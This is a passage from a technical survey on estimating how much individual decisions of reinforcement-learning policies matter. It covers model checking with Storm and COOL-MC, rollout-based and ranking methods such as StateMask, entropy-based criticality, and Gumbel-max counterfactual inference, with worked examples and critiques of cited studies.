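Replacing the order in one state at a time would distinguish between several of these explanations. The policy orders 14 units in about 600 states. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) describes how Storm can calculate the probability of an outcome from every state in the chain, including the start. Gross and colleagues used such probabilities in 2022 to find the dangerous squares in Frozen Lake. After one slip, their policy's chance of reaching the goal fell to 0.76.

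For the blood bank, the calculation would start with V(s), the value of a state under the original policy. One would then order 6 units in that state alone, add any new states that follow, and calculate Q(s,a′) over the same number of remaining steps. The difference between Q(s,a′) and V(s) is the local effect in that state.

If the local effects were small and the states all had plenty of stock, Gross's reading would hold. If the effects were large in a few states with little stock, that would mean the overall figure was small because the policy rarely reaches those states. If the effects were small even with two or three units left, either later orders compensate or the query doesn't measure the damage. Repeating the calculation with expected penalties would help to decide which. Comparing both orders with the best available one in the same state would show whether 14 units was a good choice.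 The model is small enough for this, since Storm has already found the optimal policy for it.

### More expensive bridge repairs

In the bridge study, each bridge has a condition from 9 (excellent) down to 0 (failed). Every year for 20 years, the policy chooses whether to do nothing to each bridge (cost 0), make a minor repair (1), make a major repair (2) or replace it (4). The budget of 10 units renews every four years. Gross replaced every minor repair with a major one, which changed 37 of the 63 affordable combinations of actions. The probability of using up the budget rose about nineteenfold, from roughly one run in 850,000 to one in 45,000. Gross takes this increase as a measure of how much the policy's cautious spending depends on cheap repairs.

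The increase makes sense, but its size is hard to interpret because of how the model handles unaffordable actions. When the policy selects an action that the budget does not cover, the model substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order, which is to do nothing to any bridge. The policy's most common choice is two minor repairs and one major repair, which cost 4 units. The replacement turns this choice into three major repairs, which cost 6, so a budget of 10 units falls to 4 after the first such year. If the policy makes the same choice in the second year, the budget does not cover it, so the model substitutes doing nothing and the 4 units remain.

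The query counts only a budget of exactly zero, so it would miss this shortage, and the reported probability may greatly understate how often the budget is too small for the repairs the altered policy chooses. The comparison also mixes two changes, since repairs are more thorough in some years and may be skipped in others. The original policy may trigger the rule as well, since two years at a cost of 4 leave only 2. Counting the substitutions before and after the replacement would show how much they matter, and the probability of a bridge failure would show whether the skipped repairs do any harm. Gross reports only the budget figure for this replacement.

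COOL-MC applies the same rule to other models, so it could also distort the platelet result. If the network outputs an order of 14 when 20 units are in stock, the guard forbids it and the model orders nothing. An order of 6 would be allowed, so replacing 14 with 6, which is meant to reduce the order, would actually raise it from 0 to 6.

The discussion section of the bridge study states that using major repairs instead of full replacements everywhere leaves the probability of a bridge failure at 3.55 per cent, and concludes that full replacement is "entirely dispensable". The results section includes only the run with minor repairs. If the figure is right, the reason may simply be that this policy hardly ever replaces a bridge in the states it reaches. The figure would not show that a better policy could do without replacements, and the best possible policy in this model has a failure probability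 of zero.

### What "exact" covers

The calculation has no sampling error, but Storm normally works with rounded numbers. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* says that for queries without a time limit, the usual methods improve an approximation step by step and may stop too early. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) gives an example where Storm returned the wrong answer both by default and in a mode meant to guarantee accuracy. Only its exact mode, which calculates with fractions, returned the correct answer.

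In the work on network weights, Gross allows a margin of 10⁻⁴ for Storm's numerical error. Both budget probabilities in the bridge study are smaller than that margin. They could still be accurate because the margin is a precaution and the actual error may be far smaller, but the calculation would be worth repeating with fractions.

The model is a larger source of error. The bridge study uses invented rates of deterioration, and the platelet model caps demand at 20 units a day. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) uses an MDP that other researchers built from about 17,000 patient records. Storm can calculate a survival probability in that model exactly, but any error in the estimated transition probabilities carries over into the answer.

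Model size is the main practical limit. In 2022, Gross and colleagues tested COOL-MC on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory, on a task where an agent must avoid two moving obstacles. On a ten-by-ten grid, the full MDP had about 1.1 million states and 119 million transitions, too many for Storm. The induced chain still had a million states, because chance alone could lead to almost any state, but it had only 29 million transitions. Building it took 52 minutes, and checking it took less than four. On a twelve-by-twelve grid, the chain had three million states and the check failed. The bridge chain for the budget query had 27,033 states and took less than a minute to build and check.

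When the policy is a language model, querying it can take most of the time. One small reasoning model needed more than four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake. Each replacement that leads to new states requires further queries.

COOL-MC also needs a finite set of states and discrete actions, so it cannot directly handle the continuous movements of a robot arm. The policy must be memoryless, meaning its action depends only on the current state. An agent that uses its whole conversation history would need that history in the state, and the number of states would grow with every exchange. Finally, COOL-MC needs the transition probabilities written out in PRISM. A simulator that only produces runs does not provide them, even if it is very accurate.

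## Estimating effects from simulated runs and ranking decisions

In games and physics simulators, one usually has to use sampling to estimate the effect of a replacement. One saves the simulator in state s and runs it from there many times, starting half of the runs with the policy's own action and half with the reference action a′. The policy makes every later choice in both groups. The average outcome of the first group estimates V(s), the average of the second estimates Q(s,a′), and the difference between them estimates the local effect.

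### The cost of a direct comparison

The estimate varies from one batch of runs to the next. Its standard error, the typical size of this variation, is

√((σ₁² + σ₂²) / n)

for n runs with each action, where σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the two outcomes. If the outcome is success with probability p and failure otherwise, its variance is p(1 − p). For the true difference to equal four standard errors, one therefore needs

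n = 16 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs with each action. When the delivery robot is on the ice, driving slowly succeeds with probability 0.9 and driving fast with 0.5, so n is 34. For its choice of route, with success rates of 0.98 and 0.97, n is about 7,800.

For a single decision, a threshold of two standard errors might be enough, and it takes a quarter as many runs. But in a test of a thousand decisions, about fifty would pass that threshold even if none of them mattered. The top decision in a noisy ranking is also probably there partly by luck, so its effect should be estimated again from fresh runs.

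The number of runs needed to estimate an effect depends on where they begin. Over complete runs, driving fast on the ice lowers the robot's success rate from 0.98 to 0.90. Detecting this difference takes about 270 complete runs with each action, because the robot never reaches the ice in four out of five runs. It takes less computation to estimate the effect from runs that start on the ice and multiply it by the probability of reaching the ice, which can be estimated from ordinary runs of the policy.

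Using the same random numbers for both actions can further reduce the number of runs needed. A simulator generates its chance events from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed gives the same events. At the blood bank, a run that orders 14 units and a run that orders 6 could face the same demand every day, so an unusually busy week would affect both and largely cancel out of the difference. The variance of the difference falls from σ₁² + σ₂² to σ₁² + σ₂² − 2c, where c is the covariance of the paired outcomes.

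On the ice, suppose that one random number between 0 and 1 decides each delivery. At slow speed the delivery succeeds if the number is below 0.9, and at fast speed if it is below 0.5. The outcomes then differ only when the number lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and 24 pairs of runs are enough. If one number could decide the outcome on both routes in the same way, about 1,600 pairs would be enough instead of the 7,800. In practice the reduction is often smaller. For example, an extra shot in a game may use up a random number that would otherwise have moved an enemy, and from then on the two runs have little in common.

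Paired runs can also measure the effect of changing how a policy decides. *Learning When to Think* (2026) studies policies that can spend more or less computation on each choice, and describes two ways to measure the effect of cutting that computation short using runs paired by seed. The first starts each pair of runs from a saved state and lets the same policy continue in both, which isolates the effect of a single decision. The second compares full rollouts, so the result also includes changes in which states the policy visits later.

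This method requires a simulator that can restore a saved state, including anything the policy cannot see, such as an opponent's next move. Without one, each run has to start from the beginning and may never reach that state. The robot reaches the ice in one run out of five, so getting 34 usable runs takes about 170 attempts for each action.

Even with a good simulator, testing each decision separately soon requires a lot of computation. Comparing the policy's action with one alternative in each of 5,000 states takes 340,000 runs at 34 runs per action, and 78 million at 7,800 runs per action.

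### Many replacements in one run

Pouget, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, replace many decisions in every run, so each run helps evaluate many decisions at once. They adapted spectrum-based fault localisation, a technique for finding bugs in programs. A tester runs the program on many inputs and records which statements each run executes. Statements that appear more often in failing runs than in passing ones are suspicious. The adapted method applies the same comparison to default actions taken in particular states.

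The user first decides what counts as a pass. In CartPole, where the policy pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole, a run passes if it lasts all 200 steps. When a run first reaches a state, a default action replaces the policy's action there with a set probability, and the same choice applies if the run returns to that state. Pouget and colleagues mainly used repeating the previous action as the default. They set the probability of replacement at 0.4 for CartPole and 0.2 for their other tasks. If it is too high, nearly every run fails, and if it is too low, the default is never tried in many states.

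Each run tests every state it passes through, so 5,000 runs were enough to rank all the states in CartPole. Exact states rarely recur in CartPole or Atari games, so Pouget and colleagues merged similar ones. They rounded the cart's position and speed, and reduced each Atari screen to 18 by 14 grey pixels. Each "state" in the ranking may therefore represent many different situations.

Suppose an agent has to find the gap in a wall, and 100 runs pass through each of two states. In one state the agent has to turn towards the gap, and in the other it is in the middle of a corridor.

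| State | Policy's action, run passes | Policy's action, run fails | Default, run passes | Default, run fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | 48 | 32 | 2 | 18 |
| Corridor | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |

The Ochiai score is one of the four fault-localisation formulas that Pouget and colleagues use. For each state, it divides the number of failing runs that took the default there by √(F × D), where F is the number of failing runs that visited the state and D is the number of all runs that took the default there. The turn scores 18/√(50 × 20) = 0.57 and the corridor scores 10/√(50 × 20) = 0.32, so the turn correctly ranks higher.

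The printed definitions reverse the counts. In the original formula, the numerator counts failing runs that executed the suspicious statement, but Pouget and colleagues define "executed" as following the policy's own action. This definition gives the turn a score of 32/√(50 × 80) = 0.51 and the corridor 40/√(50 × 80) = 0.63. Decisions would then rank higher if the agent followed them in failing runs. This is hard to reconcile with the good results from the top-ranked states, so it is probably a slip in the description. McNamee and Chockler repeat the definition. Anyone reusing the method should test it on a case with a known answer.

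Even with the counts the right way round, the score does not measure the size of an effect. In the corridor, half of the runs fail with either action, yet the score is 0.32. In a state where 90 per cent of runs fail with either action, the score would be about 0.42. States that agents reach only when a run is already going badly can therefore rank too high. A state visited only once, in a failing run that took the default, gets the maximum score of 1.

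A better estimate from the same counts is the difference in failure rate between runs that take the default and runs that take the policy's action. At the turn, 90 per cent of runs fail with the default and 40 per cent with the policy's action, a difference of 50 percentage points. In the corridor the difference is zero. Because the coin toss is random, this difference estimates a real replacement effect, but for an agent that also takes the default in about a fifth of its other states.

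### Keeping only the top-ranked decisions

To test their ranking, Pouget and colleagues built pruned policies, which keep the original action in the highest-ranked states and take the default action everywhere else. They measured how much of the policy they had to keep to recover 90 per cent of its performance. For Atari games, zero per cent is the score of a random policy. The combined ranking uses whichever of the four formulas does best at each point.

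| Task | States kept, ranked | States kept, random order | Steps using the policy's action, ranked | Steps using the policy's action, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | 49% | 99% | 76% | 98% |
| CartPole | 31% | 65% | 22% | 69% |
| Pong | 21% | 79% | 42% | 78% |
| Breakout | 10% | 100% | 54% | 99% |

The share of states and the share of steps can differ a lot because a policy visits some states far more often than others. In Breakout, a tenth of the states accounts for more than half of the steps. Ranking states by how often they occur therefore looks good when measured by the share of states, but the resulting policy hardly ever takes the default action.

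The four tasks in the table are among the more favourable. Of the 23 Atari games in the main results, six never reached 90 per cent: Alien, Bank Heist, Boxing, Chopper Command, Road Runner and Yars' Revenge. In 13 of the other 17, the pruned policy still used the original action in at least 84 per cent of steps. Demon Attack needed only 20 per cent of its states, but these covered 98 per cent of the steps, so the result is little evidence that most decisions were unnecessary.

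Boxing failed mainly because the sample missed many states. About 75 per cent of the states the pruned policy visited had not appeared during the ranking, and it took the default action in all of them. Even with every ranked state restored, it recovered only 30 per cent of the original performance. Pouget and colleagues suggest collecting more runs, merging more states, or keeping the policy's own action in states that have no rank.

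The share of decisions that "matter" in an individual game also clearly depends on the choice of default. With random actions as the default, the share of steps needed rose from 42 to 96 per cent in Pong and from 54 to 95 per cent in Breakout. Berzerk, Qbert and Riverraid no longer reached 90 per cent, although Phoenix improved. Because the change was small in most games, Pouget and colleagues conclude that the choice does not affect their overall findings.

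Using "repeat the previous action" as the default also makes the ranking favour changes of action. In MiniGrid, turns scored higher than steps in a straight line, where the default is usually the policy's own action and the replacement therefore has no effect. The ranking is useful for summarising a route but may miss a decision to keep going that matters as much as a turn.

One experiment used the CartPole ranking to compare a good policy with one whose training had stopped early. The two policies chose the same action in about 80 per cent of the top tenth of states, compared with about 64 per cent of all the states considered. Pouget and colleagues suggest that policies learn what to do in the most important states first, so good and mediocre policies differ mostly in lower-ranked states.

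A pruned policy tests a ranking only indirectly, because it combines each decision with many defaults. Suppose the delivery robot's default is to take the long route and drive fast. With no original decisions left, the robot succeeds with probability 0.97, which is 99 per cent of the original 0.98. Restoring decisions in order of local effect starts with the decision on the ice, then the one on the dry floor. Neither changes anything, because the robot still takes the long route. Restoring the choice of route first lowers success to 0.86, because the robot now drives fast over the ice. A correct ranking of single replacements therefore looks useless here, and restoring a good decision can make the pruned policy worse.

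Pouget and colleagues also found such reversals. Their graphs show the best performance reached with a given share of states or fewer, so drops in performance do not appear. The combined ranking has a further advantage over a single ranking because it can use a different formula at each point.

McNamee and Chockler used the same kind of test to evaluate a more direct ranking, which replaces the fault-localisation score with an estimate of C(s,a), the effect from the start compared with a random action. In 20 MiniGrid environments with lava to avoid, their pruned policies performed about as well as those based on fault localisation. They argue that their score is easier to interpret because it estimates a causal effect. The two rankings could still order individual decisions quite differently, since pruned policies can earn similar rewards while keeping different states.

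The methods differ more clearly in other games. *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking* (Levin and Chockler, 2023) scored groups of states together. In Bowling and Krull, the two games that suited it best, this method recovered most of the reward with a noticeably smaller share of states than fault localisation needed. In Bowling, ranking states by frequency needed even fewer states.

A fair control should change about as much of the policy's behaviour as the ranking does. *Learning When to Think* compares its selected decisions with random sets of the same size, averaged over ten draws. Sets of the same size may involve different amounts of computation, so it also describes a baseline that adds random decisions until it has removed the same total computation as the selected set. For pruned policies, a similar control would match the number of steps changed as well as the number of states.

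### Learning where random actions do no harm

*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a second network, called a mask, to find the decisions that do not matter, instead of scoring states from a fixed set of runs. At each step the mask either keeps the original policy's action or "blinds" the policy by replacing its action with a random one. The original policy never changes. A state counts as important if the mask is likely to keep the policy's action there.

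If η is the expected total reward, training minimises

|η(masked policy) − η(original policy)|,

while requiring the mask to blind at least a set share of steps. Without that requirement, never blinding the policy would be a perfect solution. The absolute value also causes trouble, because training may overshoot the target in one direction and then in the other. The method therefore limits how much the mask can change in each update. It needs only the policy's observations and actions, without access to its network or value estimates.

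In ten games, the masked policies' average reward differed from the original by 5.2 per cent on average and by 15 per cent at most. This shows that the masks found many steps where random actions did little harm. To check the important steps, Cheng and colleagues took recorded runs and used the mask's scores to select a stretch covering 10 to 40 per cent of each one. They returned the game to the start of that stretch, forced random actions until its end and then let the policy finish. The score for this test is

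log(d/d_max) − log(l/L),

where d is the change in reward, d_max the largest possible change, and l/L the share of the run that received random actions. If randomising a tenth of a run causes half of the largest possible change, the score is log 5, or about 1.6 with natural logarithms.

StateMask scored higher than the three other methods tested in all ten games. This test is closer to action replacement than pruning is, because the original policy makes all the decisions outside the selected stretch. But it measures a whole stretch of steps, so it cannot confirm the importance of any single step.

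An attack on the policy gave similar results. Attacking the 10 per cent of steps in Pong that StateMask rated most important lowered the win rate by 85 percentage points. Attacking steps selected by EDGE, which fits a statistical model to recorded runs, lowered it by 63 points, and selecting steps by the gap between the best and average action values lowered it by 36. Selecting states by their value V(s) lowered it by only 0.4 points, as expected, since a state can be very good whatever the agent does next. In Connect 4, StateMask beat EDGE by only two points, which is within the variation between repeated trials.

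Cheng and colleagues also showed 41 people videos of a simulated penalty kick with the important steps highlighted. StateMask's selection was preferred by 71 per cent when the agent played well and by 59 per cent when it played less well. Participants judged which selection best matched their intuition, so their answers do not show whether the highlighted steps decided the result.

The masks can miss important decisions whose effects cancel out. Suppose a random action in one state would lower the success rate by ten points because the policy decides well there, while in another it would raise the rate by ten points because the policy makes a mistake. If blinding both leaves the success rate unchanged, the mask may treat both as unimportant. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The mask also does not measure how much a decision changes the success rate. It outputs the probability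 of leaving the action alone, which depends partly on how much blinding the training requires.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) simplified the training in *RICE* by assuming that, in every state, a random action is on average no better than the policy's own choice. The performance difference identity then implies that blinding can never raise the expected reward, so the absolute value is unnecessary. The mask can instead maximise the reward of the blinded policy plus a small bonus α for each blinded step. This cut training time by 16.8 per cent on average, with fidelity scores similar to StateMask's.

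The assumption is least plausible for a poor policy, which may do worse than chance in some states. In the StateMask experiments, maximising reward alone gave less faithful explanations for policies that had not trained well. The fidelity results for RICE suggest that the simpler version can still work in practice, but they do not guarantee that it will for a policy that makes serious mistakes.

RICE uses the masks to find a policy's important states, then improves the policy by restarting some training runs from those states and rewarding exploration from there. In a driving simulator, the average score rose from 10.3 to 17.0, compared with 11.7 when training restarted from randomly chosen states of the policy's runs. In a network defence task, the score improved from −23.6 to −20.0, while random restarts lowered it to −25.9. On four simulated robots, random restarts did nearly as well as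 restarts from important states. Cheng and colleagues point out that a policy can already be choosing the best action in a critical state, in which case further training can improve little there.

Both methods need a simulator in which an agent can safely take random actions. A later paper, *MAGIC-MASK*, extends masks to groups of agents that share information about masked states. It lists the amount of computation required among StateMask's limits.

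### Cheaper signs of an important decision

Some methods avoid extra runs by using numbers the policy already produces. One common score for a state is the gap between its best and worst action values. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) traces this idea to work from 2013 and 2018, and describes a version that uses the network's highest and lowest action scores. If the action values are accurate and the policy picks the best action, this gap is the local effect of replacing that action with the worst one. But many networks output preferences that do not predict rewards, and even a network trained to predict rewards may be wrong about actions it has rarely tried.

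Another sign is entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions. It is zero if the policy always picks the same action and highest if it picks all of them equally often. *CARL* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests entropy on language-model agents that answer questions by searching the web. It defines a state's criticality as the standard deviation of the final reward when the agent samples a new action in that state and from then on always takes its most likely action.

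They measured this in 294 states from 70 tasks. In more than half, resampling the action made almost no difference to the reward, while in about 10 per cent the reward had a standard deviation above 0.4. Choosing search terms and web pages tended to matter more than reading results or writing the answer. Entropy was significantly higher in the critical states (p = 0.002), with an effect size (Cliff's delta) of 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means a randomly chosen critical state has higher entropy than a randomly chosen uncritical one about 71 per cent of the time. Entropy is therefore a useful hint, but ranking states by it will misplace many of them.

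Shen and colleagues introduced the shortcut because measuring criticality directly requires many extra runs. Their training method, CARL, samples more alternatives where entropy is high and updates the model only on actions from states where it has tried more than one. With one small reasoning model, CARL reached an average F1 score, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, of 58.4, compared with 57.0 for a standard method. It also updated the model on 32 actions per question instead of 81. When the extra samples came from randomly chosen states, the score was 56.2. Entropy therefore helped to decide where to train, but it could do so without ranking replacement effects accurately.

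*Know your Trajectory* (2025) treats entropy in the opposite way. It starts from the gap between the best and worst action values and proposes giving more weight to states where the policy is confident (has low entropy). The reasoning is that a choice matters less if several actions are almost equally good.

The two approaches pick out different decisions. Suppose that one action always succeeds, another always fails, and the policy chooses the good one 99 per cent of the time. Replacing its choice with the bad action lowers the success rate by 0.99, so success depends heavily on this decision. But Shen and colleagues' criticality is only √(0.99 × 0.01), or about 0.1, because the policy rarely chooses the bad action. If it chose at random between the two actions, the criticality would be 0.5. High entropy is therefore better for finding decisions that training could still improve than for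 finding decisions that the policy already gets right.

Later work defines critical states in other ways. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) looks for states where an improved policy's action probabilities differ most from the original's. This finds decisions that need to change, but a vital decision that is already correct would score close to zero. *Critical-State RL* (2026), which deals with agents that use tools over many turns, requires, among other conditions, that a label for the decision be available within a few turns. This condition makes a state convenient for training but doesn't measure how much its action affects the final result.

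For robots, *DiVeR* (2026) samples several movements from a fixed policy and measures how much their internal representations differ. In its example, the representations are close together while the arm moves through free space and spread out just before it grasps an object. This method requires no extra runs in the environment, but a large difference does not show that any of the movements would fail. Ciftci and colleagues tested for failure more directly by disturbing the robot's actions.

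Scores that are quick to compute can still reduce the computation needed for rollouts if they are used to choose which states to test first. But a shortlist based only on entropy or disagreement would leave out decisions that the policy makes with confidence, including any that are wrong. Testing a random sample of the remaining states as well would show how often the shortlist misses a large effect.

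## What would have happened in this particular run

Rollouts and model checkers estimate averages. They show that driving fast on the ice lowers the delivery robot's chance of success from 0.9 to 0.5, which is what someone choosing a speed for the next delivery needs to know. But suppose the robot has just driven slowly onto the ice and failed, and the customer asks whether driving fast would have saved this parcel. New rollouts can't answer that, because each one samples new random events, and the customer is asking about the ones that occurred in this run. The failure is evidence about what those were.

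Causation researchers call the question about averages interventional and the question about an observed run counterfactual. In these terms, most "counterfactual action replacement" is interventional. The difference matters in medical malpractice, an example given in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019), where establishing fault requires showing that the injury would not have happened "but for" the breach in the standard of care. Showing that a treatment helps most patients is not enough, because it may have made no difference to the patient in question.

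### Separating luck from the decision

A structural causal model describes each variable as a fixed function of its causes and a chance factor. For an MDP, this means

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, uₜ),

where uₜ stands for everything random at step t. Once uₜ is fixed, the state and action completely determine what comes next. The function f and the distribution of uₜ must together reproduce the transition probabilities of the MDP.

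With such a model, one can answer a counterfactual question in three steps, which come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and which *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) summarises:

1. Abduction: infer from the observed run which values the chance factors probably had.
2. Action: replace the action in question.
3. Prediction: run the model again with the new action and the inferred chance factors.

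An interventional calculation skips the first step and draws the chance factors afresh.

The simplified blood bank with two deliveries shows what the first step adds. Ordering one unit for the first day instead of two makes the careful policy's result 2.5 worse on average. But if the records show that hospitals wanted one unit that day, the smaller order would have made the result no worse, and if they wanted two, it would have made it 5 worse.

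This answer is exact because the bank can work out the day's chance factors from its records. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) divides chance factors into a visible part, which can be worked out from the recorded transition, and a hidden part. At the blood bank, demand is visible. The only further assumption is that hospitals would have asked for the same number of units whatever the bank had ordered.

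### When the luck is hidden

On the ice, the record shows only whether the delivery succeeded. Under the MDP's transition probabilities, driving slowly succeeds with probability 0.9 and driving fast with probability 0.5. Let b be the probability that conditions are such that both speeds would succeed. Then b is at most 0.5, the probability that driving fast succeeds. It is at least 0.9 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.4, because the probability that at least one speed would succeed, 0.9 + 0.5 − b, cannot exceed 1. Nothing else in the MDP restricts b.

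If the robot drove slowly and succeeded, the probability that driving fast would also have succeeded is b/0.9, which lies between 0.444 and 0.556. If it drove slowly and failed, the probability that driving fast would have succeeded is (0.5 − b)/0.1, which can be anything from 0 to 1.

| How the two outcomes go together | "Fast" succeeds, given that "slow" succeeded | "Fast" succeeds, given that "slow" failed |
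|---|---|---|
| Fast succeeds only when slow would too | 0.556 | 0 |
| The outcomes are unrelated | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fast succeeds whenever slow would fail | 0.444 | 1 |

Each row is physically possible. If every failure is a skid, and more speed only makes skidding worse, the first row holds. If a slow robot fails only by getting stuck in slush that a faster one would plough through, the last row holds. No number of test drives can show which row is correct, because the robot can cross a given patch at a given moment at only one speed, and drives at each speed would give the same 0.9 and 0.5 under all three rows.

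Running a simulator twice with the same seed gives a definite answer, but that answer depends on how the programmer turned random numbers into events. In the earlier paired runs on the ice, a delivery succeeded when the random number was below 0.9 at slow speed or below 0.5 at fast speed, so the runs follow the first row. If fast deliveries instead succeeded when the number was 0.5 or higher, the runs would follow the last row, with the same success rates.

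### Counterfactual stability and the Gumbel-max model

To get a single answer, one has to assume something about how the outcomes go together. Oberst and Sontag propose counterfactual stability. Suppose outcome i occurred, and let pᵢ be its probability under the actual action and pᵢ′ its probability under the alternative. The assumption is that the alternative could have led to a different outcome j only if

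pⱼ′/pⱼ > pᵢ′/pᵢ.

The result changes only to an outcome whose probability rose by a larger factor, or fell by a smaller one, than the original outcome's did.

On the ice, switching from slow to fast multiplies the probability of failure by 5 and that of success by 0.556. Stability therefore rules out success at the fast speed in runs where slow driving failed, so the second number in the table is 0. Fast driving succeeds in 0.5 of all runs and slow driving in 0.9, so the first number must be 0.5/0.9, or 0.556. Stability therefore selects the top row. Oberst and Sontag prove that with two actions and two outcomes, stability always implies monotonicity, an older assumption in epidemiology that the action with the better success rate never does worse in an individual case. That assumption is plausible for skidding but wrong for slush.

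With more outcomes, stability may not determine the answer. In one of their examples, four outcomes have probabilities of 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 under the actual action and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 under the alternative. The second outcome occurred. Suppose a single random number picks the outcome from intervals laid end to end. The alternative then leads to the third outcome if the intervals are in numerical order, but to the fourth if the last two are swapped. Stability rules out the third outcome, because the alternative makes it less likely without making the second less likely, but still allows any split of probability between the second and the fourth.

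The Gumbel-max model picks one split. It gives every possible next state its own random number g, drawn from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a long right tail), and the process moves to the state with the highest total of

log P(s′|s,a) + g.

This procedure reproduces any set of transition probabilities. To answer a counterfactual question, one samples values of g that would have produced the observed transition, then uses the same values with the new action's probabilities to find which outcome has the highest total. In the four-outcome example, the second outcome still occurs with probability 0.77, and the fourth occurs instead with probability 0.23.

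Those figures come from the shape of the Gumbel distribution, not from data. Oberst and Sontag knew of no other general model that satisfies stability, but *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) reports that later research found some. Gumbel-max can also produce odd results, as Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) show with a small example in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*. From state 0, a process moves to states 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. From state 1, it moves to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. After a move from 0 to 1 is observed, Gumbel-max gives a probability of 0.65, instead of 0.6, that the process would have reached state 2 if it had started in state 1. But states 0 and 2 were equally likely from state 0 and neither occurred, so the observation gives no reason to favour either.

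### Checking a policy against past patients

Oberst and Sontag used the model to find cases worth a doctor's attention. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, under a nearly optimal treatment policy. They then hid the patients' glucose levels and whether they had diabetes, estimated an MDP from the remaining data, and trained a new policy on it. Standard methods predicted that the new policy would do better than the original, but it did worse in the simulator.

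The average over counterfactual runs was just as optimistic, because it relied on the same faulty MDP. The individual runs were more useful. In about 10 per cent of cases, the patient had died, but the model predicted that they would most likely have lived under the new policy. In one of these, the new policy stopped all treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The MDP did not include glucose, so it predicted a quick discharge. A doctor with the patient's chart could have spotted the mistake. The method therefore helped to locate an error in the model, even though the same error produced the prediction that this patient would have lived.

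### Searching for a better sequence of actions

One can also ask which few changes would have helped most. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, search for the best alternative to a recorded sequence that differs from it in at most k actions. They use Gumbel-max to calculate the counterfactual transition probabilities P̃ at each step of the run, then work backwards from the end. Let h(s,r,c) be the best expected reward over the last r steps from state s with c changes still available. It is the larger of two quantities:

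- keep the recorded action a: R(s,a) + Σ P̃(s′|s,a) h(s′,r−1,c)
- switch to the best other action a′: R(s,a′) + Σ P̃(s′|s,a′) h(s′,r−1,c−1)

For n states, m actions and T steps, the search is quick because its running time grows in proportion to n²mTk. Estimating the transition probabilities takes longer, about a minute per run in synthetic tests with 20 states and 10 actions. Because some luck remains uncertain, the search returns a policy, which can produce different action sequences depending on how the alternative run unfolds.

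Action replacement lets the policy choose the later actions after a change, but here every later action stays as recorded unless the search changes it too, which counts as another change. If the blood bank had ordered less on Friday, its policy might have ordered more on Monday, but this search would keep the recorded Monday order unless it made a second change.

Tsirtsis and colleagues applied the method to records of 73 patients who had received cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. The state was the severity of symptoms on a five-level scale, and the action was the theme of the session, one of 11. Changing up to three sessions would have improved the expected outcome only slightly for most patients, but by more than 3 per cent for 20 per cent of patients and by 9.5 per cent for one. For that patient, around the time the symptoms began to worsen, the search repeatedly replaced work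 on thought patterns with behavioural activation, which encourages patients to take up activities again. A clinical psychologist considered these changes sensible.

The small gains could mean that the therapists had chosen well, as Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest. They could also arise because the state contains so little information. Therapists may choose a theme because of something the severity score leaves out, in which case the theme's estimated effect also includes the effect of that factor.

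An improvement found this way doesn't show that the original decision was a mistake, because the search uses some information about how chance events turned out. The delivery robot is right to take the short route, which succeeds with probability 0.98, against 0.97 for the long one. In a run where the short route led to ice, the robot's chance of success fell to 0.9, so the long route looks better in hindsight (assuming that conditions in the corridor are independent of the ice). Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that even an optimal policy can look suboptimal in retrospect.

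### When the record stops mattering

The further an alternative run moves from the recorded one, the less the record may help determine what would have happened in it. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024) show in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* that the observation can lose its influence completely in the Gumbel-max model. This happens whenever the recorded state and action could not have led to any of the next states possible in the alternative run. The "counterfactual" probabilities are then those of the original MDP, so the explanation is no longer about the observed run.

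They therefore restrict the search to states from which the alternative run can return to the record's influence within a set number of steps. In a four-by-four grid, the recorded run fell into a dangerous square at step 3. Every permitted alternative ended in the same square when the limit was six steps or fewer, but with a limit of seven the search found a route to the goal with the highest possible value. In a model of an epidemic with nine healthy people and one infected, the best unrestricted answer was to vaccinate the infected person at once, which is good advice for anyone starting in that position and doesn't depend on the record of a particular outbreak.

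The restriction also makes the problem smaller. The epidemic model shrank from 19,355 states to 157 with a limit of six steps, and a sepsis model from 6,996 to 3,477. However, a disastrous run may have no good alternative close to it. In the sepsis model, the first few treatments largely determined whether a patient died, so a better outcome required departing far from the recorded run.

Influence in this sense also depends on how we define the model's states. Suppose the robot's state includes its battery level, and driving fast always uses more power. Then arriving after a slow drive and arriving after a fast one are different states, so Gumbel-max treats their luck as unrelated. Its results for the ice change from 0.556 and 0 to 0.5 and 0.5, even though the ice is the same.

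The blood bank has the same problem. Orders of 14 and 6 leave different numbers of fresh units, so the next day's possible states do not overlap, and Gumbel-max discards the recorded information about that day's demand. A causal model that treats demand itself as the chance factor would keep that information. When people know the source of the randomness, they should model it directly instead of relying on a general-purpose method.

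### A range instead of a single answer

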